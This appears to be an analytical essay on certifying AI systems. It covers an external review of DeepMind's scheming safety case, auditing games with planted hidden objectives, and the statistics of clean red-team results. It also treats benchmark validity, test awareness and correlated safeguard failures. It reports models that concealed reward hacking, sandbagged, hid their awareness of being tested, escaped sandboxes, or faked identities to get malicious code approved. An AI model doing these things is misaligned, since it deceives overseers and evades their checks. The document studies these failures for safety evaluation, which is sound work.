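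Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined this argument from outside the company. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months. They used a framework called Assurance 2.0, in which reviewers search for "defeaters", specific doubts that could overturn a step of the argument. The case's author must then answer each one or explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. The reviewers first read the case separately to avoid influencing one another, then divided the work of checking its logic, weighing its evidence and writing counter-arguments.

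The reviewers challenged the first step with historical examples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Neither required exceptional stealth. Both were accidents, however, so they count more against the broad claim in DeepMind's diagram, that a model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", than against the narrower claim about scheming in the text. Knight's loss was also below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm.

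Their criticism of the second step is stronger. Nine of the eleven awareness tests were much the same. They checked whether the model notices that it can finish a task only by changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. They thought only two of the five stealth tests provided meaningful support. Overall, they found moderate support for the claim that the model did badly on these particular tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the same abilities in deployment.

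Barrett and colleagues also objected that DeepMind relied almost exclusively on behavioural testing without arguing that such evidence was enough. Engineers in other safety-critical industries combine testing with formal analysis, operating experience, checks on how a product was designed and built, and independent assessment. Relying on tests alone matters here because a model may sandbag, or deliberately do worse than it can. A model presumably needs situational awareness to do this strategically, and whether it had that awareness was one of the things the tests were supposed to establish. Both parts of DeepMind's argument therefore depended on the model trying its best. The reviewers pointed out that DeepMind had not used interpretability to examine the model's internal states, or special techniques to draw out abilities it might be hiding.

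DeepMind had anticipated much of this. Phuong and her colleagues listed sandbagging as a possible problem in their paper. They also listed the small number of people they had compared the model with, and the risk that the tests would not carry over to sabotage of code or research. They still expected the case to hold for the near future, and limited it to the model's immediate successors within four months. DeepMind also told the reviewers what it meant by the main claim before they began, and had a chance to comment on a draft.

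The reviewers praised the case as unusually explicit. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment or regarded it as exploratory research, but they judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, which is demanding for a research paper. Robin Bloomfield, who co-wrote the review, also helped devise Assurance 2.0, so the review is partly a demonstration of his own framework.

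The review makes a good case that DeepMind's behavioural tests needed support from other evidence. It doesn't show that interpretability would have provided that support, because the reviewers ran no tests on Gemini. Some of the gaps they found have nothing to do with the number of methods, so scanning the model's internals would not fix them. For instance, DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" or said whether "internal deployment" meant its own offices or the whole of Google.

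### Auditing games

A more direct way to find out what a method adds is to plant a fault in a model and see who can find it. Researchers call this an auditing game. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, ran the best-known one, which Amodei cited as evidence of progress in interpretability. They trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

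Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective, using a mixture of sparse autoencoders, behavioural attacks and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model messages, and it failed. The result gives some support to using several methods, but the fourth team lacked both the weights and the training data, so the training data may have mattered more than access to the model's internals. The comparison also includes only one team with restricted access, which is a very small sample.

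Investigators struggled more in a later game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A single team tried to identify which of ten models were deliberately underperforming, or sandbagging, but behavioural methods weren't enough. Several other techniques looked promising, including sparse autoencoders and probes, which are small programs trained to detect one property from a model's activations. But the researchers explored these only after learning which models were sandbagging, information a certifier would not have. Taylor and colleagues warn that success under those conditions is not strong evidence that the techniques would have worked in the game itself.

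Auditing games with human teams are too small to produce reliable success rates, and a team can't play again once it knows the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) solved both problems by using an AI agent as the investigator. The researchers planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, in versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which produced 56 models in total. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times. Each time, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right.

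The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best extra tool. That tool used a helper model to write many different text openings, which the target model then continued outside the usual chat format. Two similar tools, which also varied the inputs and needed no access to the model's internals, reached 53.2% and 51.6%. Without the helper model, all three tools did no better than chat.

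Internal tools were less useful. They helped most on models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations and received the same weaker training. On models with the stronger training, they lowered the success rate by between three and four percentage points.

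The averages combine very different results for different behaviours. One document-trained model was biased against AI regulation, and the investigator discovered this in only one of 16 runs with chat alone. It succeeded in eight with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to regulation and criticism of governments, and in 15 with each of two of the tools that varied the inputs. None of the internal tools helped it discover another behaviour, giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. With a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the investigator found this behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions of the model. The invented users kept saying they worked at Anthropic, which gave the investigator its clue.

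Extra evidence could also mislead or go unused. One tool strengthened the model's internal representation of honesty, but the model then often confessed to faults it didn't have, and the success rate fell to 22.3%. In another case, a sparse autoencoder showed features closely related to the hidden behaviour, which was cheating on programming tests, but the investigator still asked only general questions about coding.

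Petri is an automated tool that holds long conversations with a model and looks for worrying behaviour. When the investigator could read Petri's summaries, it recognised models that gave in to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without the summaries. But it relied on them too much and explored less by itself, and its success with models that secretly favoured animal welfare fell from 60 runs to 37. Across both behaviours, the investigator therefore did about equally well with Petri (78 of 128 runs) and without it (77). If an assessor had run both investigations separately and pooled the guesses, at least 101 of the 128 would have succeeded.

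The pooled investigation would have twice as many guesses and more false leads to check, and these two behaviours differ unusually sharply. Still, the figures suggest that assessors should work separately before comparing findings, as the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case did.

Sheshadri and colleagues added one tool at a time to ordinary chat, so their experiment does not measure how well a full set of methods would work. Claude Haiku 4.5 is also a small model from 2025, and they expect that more capable investigators may need less help using such tools well. The planted faults may be easier to find than ones that arise on their own. For now, the results support using varied methods much more clearly than they support requiring interpretability. Interpretability's clearest advantage may be in other tasks, such as detecting when a model has recognised a test without saying so, as Claude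 Opus 4.6 did.

### Several evaluators

A second evaluator can be useful for the same reasons as a second method. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) notes that outsiders bring specialised knowledge and think of new ways to probe a system. Developers also accept this in principle. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), which describes practices at the industry body's member companies, lists "robust methodological independence" among the possible benefits of outside assessment.

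On September 18, 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed it, according to Jefferson Public Radio, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, and Arvind Narayanan and Daniel Kokotajlo, who hold very different views about where AI is heading. The letter asks companies to embed several organisations across the main areas of risk, each with relevant technical expertise, and to encourage evaluators to reveal where they disagree with each other and with the company's staff. Knowing about these disagreements would be especially useful to a certifier, who might otherwise see only an agreed summary.

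The signatories want evaluators to have the same access as a company's highly privileged employees, with exceptions for customers' data. Without this access, adding evaluators may not add methods, because ten organisations that can only send a model messages will all be doing some form of behavioural testing. Apollo Research (2026), an evaluation organisation, warns that without deeper access, outsiders may soon find it difficult to make or check rigorous claims about loss of control. Apollo has an interest in getting that access, but the sandbagging game supports its concern.

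OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16, 2026. Each has a different job, as Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against OpenAI and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will assess the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse the models' internals.

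OpenAI's four assessors cover more ground than one could, but they mostly divide the work. Their assignments only partly overlap, so if Transluce made a mistake about OpenAI's tests, the other three might have no reason to look for it. To check one assessor against another, OpenAI would have to give both the same question.

The assessors' access is also narrower than the signatories wanted. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons such as security or intellectual property, and will choose which employees its assessors may speak to. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

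In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the Forum's twelve member organisations are less independent than they appear. Many of them belong to a network that grew with money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk, and some people have roles in several of them. Rajiv Dattani, for example, sits on METR's board and was a founding adviser at Transluce. This doesn't show that either organisation's work is bad. But people with similar training and funders may overlook the same risks, so a certifier should consider how many different approaches the organisations use as well as how many organisations there are.

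### Cost and scarce expertise

Using several methods costs more, and skilled people may be harder to find than money. The review of DeepMind's safety case took four person-months for a single round of comments, with no testing. The researchers who investigated OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face had six days on site. Mother Jones reports that they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than human researchers'.

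Few organisations have all the experts that a proper evaluation needs. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology and his colleagues say these experts must cover fields from privacy and cybersecurity to mental health and physical safety. Companies may make the shortage worse. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, one measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one AI company from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets but leave fewer people for each assessment.

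Using several methods can be better than concentrating on one, because once a method has found most of what it can find, another week of it is worth less than a first week of something else. In AuditBench, the investigator rarely discovered the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers through ordinary chat, however many times it tried, while a different technique found it almost every time. There is still a reasonable argument that a certifier with 20 weeks of specialists' time should spend them all on one excellent red team, not on four methods for five weeks each. The AuditBench results partly support this, since a badly used tool was worse than no tool at all.

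A certifier can keep costs down by using the cheap methods first. The email agent could take an automated test before anyone hires a red team, and an agent that clearly fails would need no further testing. Barrett and colleagues say that if they had been in closer contact with DeepMind, they might have quickly rejected its safety case because of gaps they saw very early, and asked for the missing information before spending more time on it. The number of methods can also depend on what the system could do. A fixed test, a short red-teaming exercise and a monitored trial may be enough for an agent that only sorts newsletters, while one with access to every customer record warrants a more expensive investigation.

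Before requiring a method, the certifier should test it on models with planted faults and count the faults it finds that existing methods miss. This test would have ruled out AuditBench's honesty tool, and it might rule out some interpretability methods from routine certification for now. It would also make the extra cost easier to justify to a small developer.

These savings don't help much if none of the available methods works well enough. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure the risk that more capable AI systems will resist human control or take it over, and that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to game the alignment benchmarks that companies report. Pluralists are right that this is a bad time to rely on one method, but four unproven methods can also produce a long and impressive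 report that gives a certifier little reason for confidence. If an applicant claims that a very capable agent would never resist human control, the certifier may have to refuse the certificate, however many methods the assessors used.

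## How much tests of behaviour can prove on their own

If behavioural evaluation and red-teaming could show on their own that a system is safe, a certifier would have little need for proofs or internal scans. The best they can produce is a clean result, in which the system never does the harmful thing. How much a clean result proves depends on simple arithmetic and two assumptions: that the tests resemble real use, and that the model behaves the same way in both.

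### The arithmetic of a clean result

Suppose an assessor sends the email agent n messages containing hidden commands, and the agent never leaks a customer record. The agent might be unsafe, with a probability p₁ of leaking in each test, or acceptable, with a lower probability p₀ that doesn't have to be zero.

The unsafe agent gets through one test without leaking with probability 1 − p₁. If the tests are independent, it gets through all of them with probability (1 − p₁)ⁿ. The acceptable agent does so with probability (1 − p₀)ⁿ. Dividing the unsafe agent's probability by the acceptable agent's gives the likelihood ratio of a clean result:

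[(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]ⁿ

By Bayes' rule, the assessor multiplies the earlier odds that the agent is unsafe by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the test results if the agent is unsafe divided by their probability if it is acceptable. A ratio close to 0 is strong evidence that the agent is acceptable, and a ratio of 1 is no evidence at all.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the formula to 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. Kaur assumes that the acceptable system causes harm half as often as the unsafe one. If the unsafe system causes harm once in 100 prompts, it has about a 0.5% chance of a clean result, compared with 7.4% for the acceptable system. The ratio of these chances is 0.073, so an assessor who began with even odds should now put the chance that the system is unsafe at about 7%. If the unsafe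 system causes harm only once in 100,000 prompts, both systems nearly always pass. The ratio is then 0.997, and the assessor's estimate falls from 50% to 49.9%.

The table gives Kaur's results for four harm rates, with evidence in bits. Each bit halves the odds that the system is unsafe.

| Harm rate of the unsafe system | Evidence from 520 clean tests | Chance that the unsafe system passes all 520 | Clean tests needed to cut the odds tenfold |
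|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3.8 bits | 0.5% | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.38 bits | 59.4% | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.038 bits | 94.9% | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.004 bits | 99.5% | 460,514 |

When the rates are small, the evidence from n clean tests is roughly proportional to n(p₁ − p₀), so a harm that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many tests. A certifier may also need more than a tenfold change in the odds. If releasing an unsafe system would be 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, a certifier who starts from even odds needs to cut the odds that the system is unsafe a hundredfold. That takes 915 clean tests at a harm rate of 1 in 100, and 92,097 at 1 in 10,000.

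For rare harms, a single failure provides far more evidence than a clean result. If an unsafe system's harm rate is 1 in 100,000, one failure in 520 tests provides about one bit of evidence that the system is unsafe, some 266 times as much as a clean result provides that it is acceptable. If the rate is 1 in 100, one failure in 520 tests is evidence that the system is acceptable, because an unsafe one would fail about five times on average.

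A developer can always use a clean result to calculate an upper limit on the harm rate. After 520 clean tests, it can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 174. That limit is worth publishing, but it is more than 50 times too high if a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 would be unacceptable.

Even these figures overstate what many benchmarks can prove, because the formula treats every prompt as an independent trial. Benchmark writers often produce many versions of the same request, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. In an example Kaur gives, with 25 prompts in each family and a correlation of only 0.1 between their results, 520 prompts provide about as much evidence as 150 independent ones.

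Kaur, who works at the research laboratory of the security company APIsec, acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary. The bound comes from a 1983 paper on medical statistics. Kaur assumes the harm rates, since developers have published few measurements, and sets 100,000 tests as the most anyone could feasibly run. With that many tests, a clean result can halve the odds only if the unsafe system's harm rate is above about 1.4 in 100,000. The maximum is debatable, because AI can now write test prompts cheaply. But even a million independent tests would lower the limit only tenfold, to about 1.4 in a million.

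### Better tests instead of more tests

An assessor can also get more evidence from tests that better separate safe systems from unsafe ones. In the formula, p₁ and p₀ then stand for how often a particular procedure draws out harm from unsafe and acceptable systems, respectively. A skilled red team can make the gap between p₁ and p₀ much larger than a fixed list of prompts can.

Suppose a red team's campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe agents and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against the company's email agent, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, so the odds that the agent is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence about a harm with a rate of 1 in 1,000. Now suppose another team succeeds against 90% of unsafe agents and 85% of acceptable ones. Five failed campaigns by this team would provide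 less evidence than one by the first team. If a team succeeded equally often against both kinds of agent, its failure would provide no evidence about whether the agent is unsafe. Kaur chose these rates to illustrate the argument and did not measure them.

This is why attack success rate, the share of attacks that work, is a poor measure of a red team's value as evidence. Both teams succeed against 90% of unsafe agents, so a certifier who saw only that figure would rate them equally. The rate measures only how exposed a particular agent is to particular attackers. If a team steals a company's customer database, the company knows its agent is exposed without knowing how the team would have done against other agents.

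Discriminating tests are harder to use than the arithmetic suggests, for two reasons. First, an expert who sends an agent 100 messages, adjusting each based on the last reply, has run one campaign, not 100 independent tests. To repeat it, a different person would have to start without knowing what the first one learned. Second, the certifier has to know the success rates for both unsafe and acceptable agents. Researchers can estimate the rate for unsafe agents by planting a fault in a model, as they did in the auditing games. The rate for acceptable agents is harder to estimate because it requires models already shown to be acceptable.

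### A billion hours without a failure

Engineers met the same limit in ordinary software long ago. Some safety-critical aircraft equipment must average less than one failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

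Kaur's formula compares two possible harm rates, whereas Littlewood and Strigini considered every possible rate and assumed an observer who starts with no idea which is right. If a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, the observer should put its chance of running for another t hours without failing at t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000. For an even chance of a billion hours without a failure, the observer would first need to see a billion hours without one, or about 114,000 years.

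The same rule applies to the email agent if we count emails instead of hours. After 10,000 emails without a leak, there is an even chance that it will handle another 10,000 without one, but only a 9% chance that it will handle another 100,000. The company can justify more confidence only if it has very strong reasons for it before testing begins. Littlewood and Strigini found that an observer who tests for 1,000 hours and wants an even chance of a million hours without failure must more or less believe in that level of reliability from the start. Evidence that the developer's methods had worked before raised confidence, but not dramatically. Pluralists therefore can't assume that a second kind of evidence will make up for the tests that no one had time to run.

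In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini say that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and the budget. They deny having set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses, though other writers often credit them with one. Faster computers had already made much longer simulated tests affordable. But as the number of tests grows, other doubts become more important, such as whether the test equipment works and whether it detects failures.

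Another language model often judges whether an AI system has failed a test. If the judge misses one leak in five at random, the assessor can compensate by running a quarter more tests. But if it never detects a certain kind of leak, such as a medical history paraphrased by the agent, even a million tests with no detected leaks provide no evidence about leaks of that kind.

Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, object to the whole approach because software doesn't face the same chance of failure each time it runs. They imagine a program that can't handle 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020, then failed the next day. An email agent that keeps notes on past messages could hide a similar fault that appears only after months of use. They also point out that each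 new version resets the count of failure-free hours to zero, unless someone can show that the change doesn't matter.

These objections don't refute the formula, but they mean an assessor should usually treat its answer as the most a clean result could prove.

### Whether the tests resemble the work

A clean result on test messages is evidence about real messages only if the two are alike in the ways that matter. The broader question is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure, which social scientists call construct validity. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, with the help of 29 expert reviewers.

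The review found weaknesses in almost all of the benchmark papers. About 78% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, and alignment benchmarks often relied on disputed ideas such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers often couldn't tell whether one model was really better than another. Just over half the papers offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to measure.

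One of their examples is a school mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems therefore use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score doesn't predict how well it handles larger numbers. The email agent's test could have a similar flaw if every test message is in tidy English but the company's customers send forwarded chains, scanned invoices and replies in three languages.

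Most of the benchmarks measured abilities such as reasoning, and only about 8% concerned alignment, so the percentages may not apply exactly to safety tests. Two reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately. But contested definitions are probably a bigger problem for safety, and newer evidence supports the same conclusion.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Benchmarks said to measure the same ability tended to rank the models similarly, but those said to measure the same aspect of safety often did not. For refusing harmful requests, detecting unsafe content and avoiding bias, the correlation between two benchmarks was frequently close to zero or negative. A certifier could therefore change which of two agents looks safer by replacing one test of refusal with another.

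Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings of models better than a shared subject did. One popular bias test asks questions such as who is stronger, John or Maria, when the text says only that both go to the gym. A model can answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. The test's accuracy scores correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, yet developers often report this test as their only measure of bias.

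The correlations may be weak because safety consists of several loosely related things, as Desai and colleagues acknowledge, so they don't prove that the tests are bad. Desai and colleagues also found tests that behaved as intended. Benchmarks for excessive caution measured something distinct, and models that refused more harmful requests tended to refuse more harmless ones. But if safety has many parts, a clean result on one benchmark covers only the part it measures, and the certificate should name that part.

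Kaur compared two sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real chatbot questions. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real questions. Since the real questions came from ordinary users, the comparison doesn't show that the tests differ from real attacks. No large public collection of real attacks exists to compare them with, and Kaur thinks building one should take priority over expanding existing benchmarks.

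### Whether the model behaves the same way

Even perfectly realistic messages don't help if the model can tell that it is being tested and changes its behaviour. Suppose an unsafe email agent recognises half of all tests and never leaks records in those, but otherwise leaks them in 1 in 100 attacks. In testing, it will leak in 1 in 200 attacks, the same rate as the acceptable agent in Kaur's example. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so a clean result provides no evidence either way, however many tests the assessor runs. If the unsafe agent recognises more than half the tests and the acceptable agent behaves the same everywhere, a clean result makes it *more* likely that the agent is unsafe.

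Recent models often recognise tests. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites results from AISI that Anthropic published in its safety report on Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. An assessor who counted only these disclosures would have wrongly concluded that the new model recognised tests less often.

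In April 2026, Anthropic's researchers looked inside Claude Mythos Preview and found hidden awareness of evaluation in 7.6% of interactions, according to TechRadar's *Quand une IA apprend à tricher sans le dire*. Correct identification, spoken suspicion and unspoken recognition are different things, and the researchers measured them with different tests, so this figure doesn't show that Mythos Preview recognised fewer tests than Opus 4.6.

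Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model, voiced suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

For the same release, Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment that is supposed to contain them. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The natural explanation is that Anthropic made the model better behaved, but some of the drop might come from newer models suspecting a test more often, and a certifier can't tell how much from the percentages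 alone. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low, and said that it also drew on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testing and interpretability research.

Recognising a test is a problem if it changes what a model does, and the evidence suggests that it does, at least somewhat. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns that seemed to represent fake or suspicious situations. The model then mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that removing awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, while adding it reduced such behaviour.

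Neither finding shows that the models were trying to deceive anyone. Anthropic suspected that recognising a test reminds the model of its ethical principles. Even with this awareness suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 was at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models, so awareness explained only part of its improvement. But the motive makes little difference to a certifier, because a test underestimates the harm rate if the model behaves better in it than in real use, whatever the reason.

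Monitoring a system in real use would avoid part of this problem, but monitoring may be getting harder too. On December 2, 2026, the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening. The underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had anticipated. Apollo Research expects more capable models to be better at concealing their awareness of tests, which would make it harder for an assessor to know how far to discount a clean result.

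### Where testing is enough

Behavioural tests can support a claim by themselves when the harm is frequent and easy to see. A certifier could reasonably rely on them for the claim that the email agent mishandles fewer than 1 in 100 ordinary requests, or that it obeys fewer than 1 in 100 hidden commands of familiar kinds. By Kaur's figures, an agent with a failure rate of 1 in 100 has less than a 5% chance of passing 299 independent tests in a row. If the agent passes but the claim is false, the company will probably notice within weeks, because the failures will keep happening and leave visible traces.

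Ordinary mistakes may well cause most of the harm that an email agent does in its first year, and no one has a cheaper or more direct way to measure them than testing. Defenders of testing can fairly say that critics overlook this. Kaur's formula shows how little tests prove about rare harms, but Kaur still calls the view that safety benchmarks are worthless an overcorrection.

Defenders of behavioural tests can also rightly reply that some rare harms are easier to detect if the assessor tests the situations that trigger them. Suppose one email in 1,000 contains a hidden command to leak records, and an unsafe agent obeys one in 100 of these commands, so it leaks records once in 100,000 emails. To bring the agent's chance of passing below 5%, an assessor needs nearly 300,000 clean results on ordinary mail, but only 299 if every email contains a hidden command. Much of the value of red-teaming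 comes from targeting tests in this way. But the assessor has to know which situations are dangerous and estimate how often they occur, and attackers may invent others. Targeting is least useful for a harm such as resisting human control, because no one has a reliable list of the situations that would trigger it.

Concealed harms are the hardest case for behavioural tests. Tests can still catch serious misbehaviour in very capable models. CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly* reports that during an AISI test in 2026, Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol created fake identities and tried to persuade real people to approve malicious code. Such a discovery can justify refusing a certificate, but a model with no such incidents doesn't necessarily deserve one, because a model that hid its behaviour well would have the same record. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, or suppress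 a model's awareness that it is being tested and test it again. Suppressing awareness is probably the better check, but it requires access to the model's internal activity, so the assessor is no longer relying on behaviour alone.

In *Certified Uncertain*, an essay against government licensing of AI, Depp concludes much more broadly that because no finite set of tests can prove that a model will never behave unacceptably, governments should use tests to find and correct faults, not to grant permission. His premise is right, but a certificate with a threshold doesn't state that a model will never fail. The limits on testing count against certificates for particular claims, but not against one for the claim about ordinary requests.

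Defenders can also point to aviation. Strigini (2025) observes that scheduled air travel is remarkably safe, although he and Littlewood had argued that no one could show in advance that its software was as reliable as required. A system can be much safer than anyone can prove. But a certifier can't use clean test results to tell such a system from a dangerous one, and an AI model may change far more between versions than an aircraft does.

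When the evidence falls short, Littlewood and Strigini suggest that a less strict requirement could apply early in a system's use, provided that people openly decide to accept the extra risk. For the email agent, that could mean a certificate for a three-month trial in which an employee approves every message containing a customer record. The certificate would then cover the agent and the employee together.

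## Whether different methods fail together

A certifier who finds that behavioural tests fall short can add a proof, an internal scan or evidence from a trial. How much the extra method helps depends on how often it is wrong about the same systems as the tests. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten, where harm happens only if all ten fail. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If the failures are perfectly correlated, so that each safeguard fails exactly when the others do, all ten fail together one time in ten, as often as a single safeguard would.

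Real safeguards fall somewhere between failing independently and always failing together, but even a rare shared failure can make harm much more likely. Suppose the ten safeguards are independent except for one shared false assumption that disables all of them once in 1,000 times. Harm then happens at least once in 1,000 times, which is ten million times as often as if they were fully independent.

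### Training techniques with the same weaknesses

Dung and Mai checked seven AI safety techniques against seven conditions in which a technique might fail. They looked at how developers train and design models and deliberately left out safety evaluations, so their results don't show which tests a certifier should combine. But a certifier can compare tests in the same way, and many of the systems it examines will depend on the techniques they studied.

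Three of the techniques take few resources to use on today's models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training favours the kinds they rate highly. The second technique is a variant in which another AI does the rating. In the third, weak-to-strong generalisation, a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model. Dung and Mai judge that all three could fail in any of five cases: AI becomes much more capable very quickly, a model learns early in training to fake good behaviour, judging an answer is about as hard as producing it, later training on one bad habit makes the model misbehave generally, or the model draws dangerous lessons from its safety training. A developer who uses all three therefore has much less protection than three techniques that fail independently would provide.

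Dung and Mai found a more promising pair in debate and representation engineering. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Representation engineering finds patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and changes them. Representation engineering might fail on a model that fakes good behaviour, but an opponent in a debate could expose the deception. Two debaters might secretly cooperate against the judge, which isn't a problem for representation engineering. The only weakness the two methods clearly share is that a model may generalise dangerously from its training. Dung and Mai think this affects six of the seven techniques. The exception is a proposed system that answers questions without pursuing goals. It would probably be much less capable than ordinary models, so developers would have little reason to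 use it.

These are reasoned judgements, which Dung and Mai call exploratory, and they don't include failure rates. Two techniques might both be vulnerable to a sudden jump in capabilities but fail at very different points. A certifier can use this kind of comparison to find shared weaknesses, but needs another way to judge how much those weaknesses matter.

### A model of two argument legs

Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, worked out how much a second argument adds to confidence in a claim. Their example is the claim that a protection system's software fails less than once in 1,000 uses. If 4,603 tests produce no failures, an assessor can be 99% confident in the claim, but only if the tests resemble real use and are independent of one another.

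The model separates doubt about the evidence from doubt about the assumptions. Let α be the chance that the claim is false even though the assumptions are true and the tests went well. Let p be the chance that the assumptions are false. Bloomfield and Littlewood make the cautious choice of treating the claim as false whenever its leg rests on false assumptions. The total doubt from one leg is then at most

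α(1 − p) + p

If both α and p are 10%, the doubt is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.19, so the assessor can be 81% confident. More tests would reduce α, but even unlimited testing would leave the 10% doubt about the assumptions. A second leg is useful mainly because it may rest on different assumptions.

Now suppose there are two legs of this kind, and let r be the chance that both sets of assumptions are false. Bloomfield and Littlewood again make a cautious choice and assume that two sound legs give no more confidence than one. The doubt is therefore α as long as at least one leg is sound, and total if neither is:

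α(1 − r) + r

If the two sets of assumptions are independent, r is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, and confidence rises to 89.1%. If both sets are false together 5% of the time, confidence is 85.5%. If each set is false whenever the other is, r is 10% and confidence is 81%, the same as with one leg.

Confidence in the claim depends on how cautious the assumptions are. If two sound legs of the argument made the claim certain, and the legs were independent, confidence would be 97.2%, though Bloomfield and Littlewood think this may be unrealistically optimistic.

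They also consider a mixed case that combines a statistical test with a mathematical proof. If the proof's assumptions are true, it leaves no doubt about the claim, so the proof alone gives 90% confidence when there is a 10% chance that its assumptions are false. If they are false, the assessor still has the test. The combined doubt is α(p − r) + r, which under independence is 0.1 × 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.019, so confidence is 98.1%. The table applies the same formulas to other values of r.

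| Chance that both sets of assumptions are false | Confidence from two statistical tests | Confidence from a proof and a statistical test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (never false together) | 90.0% | 99.0% |
| 1% (independent) | 89.1% | 98.1% |
| 5% | 85.5% | 94.5% |
| 10% (always false together) | 81.0% | 90.0% |

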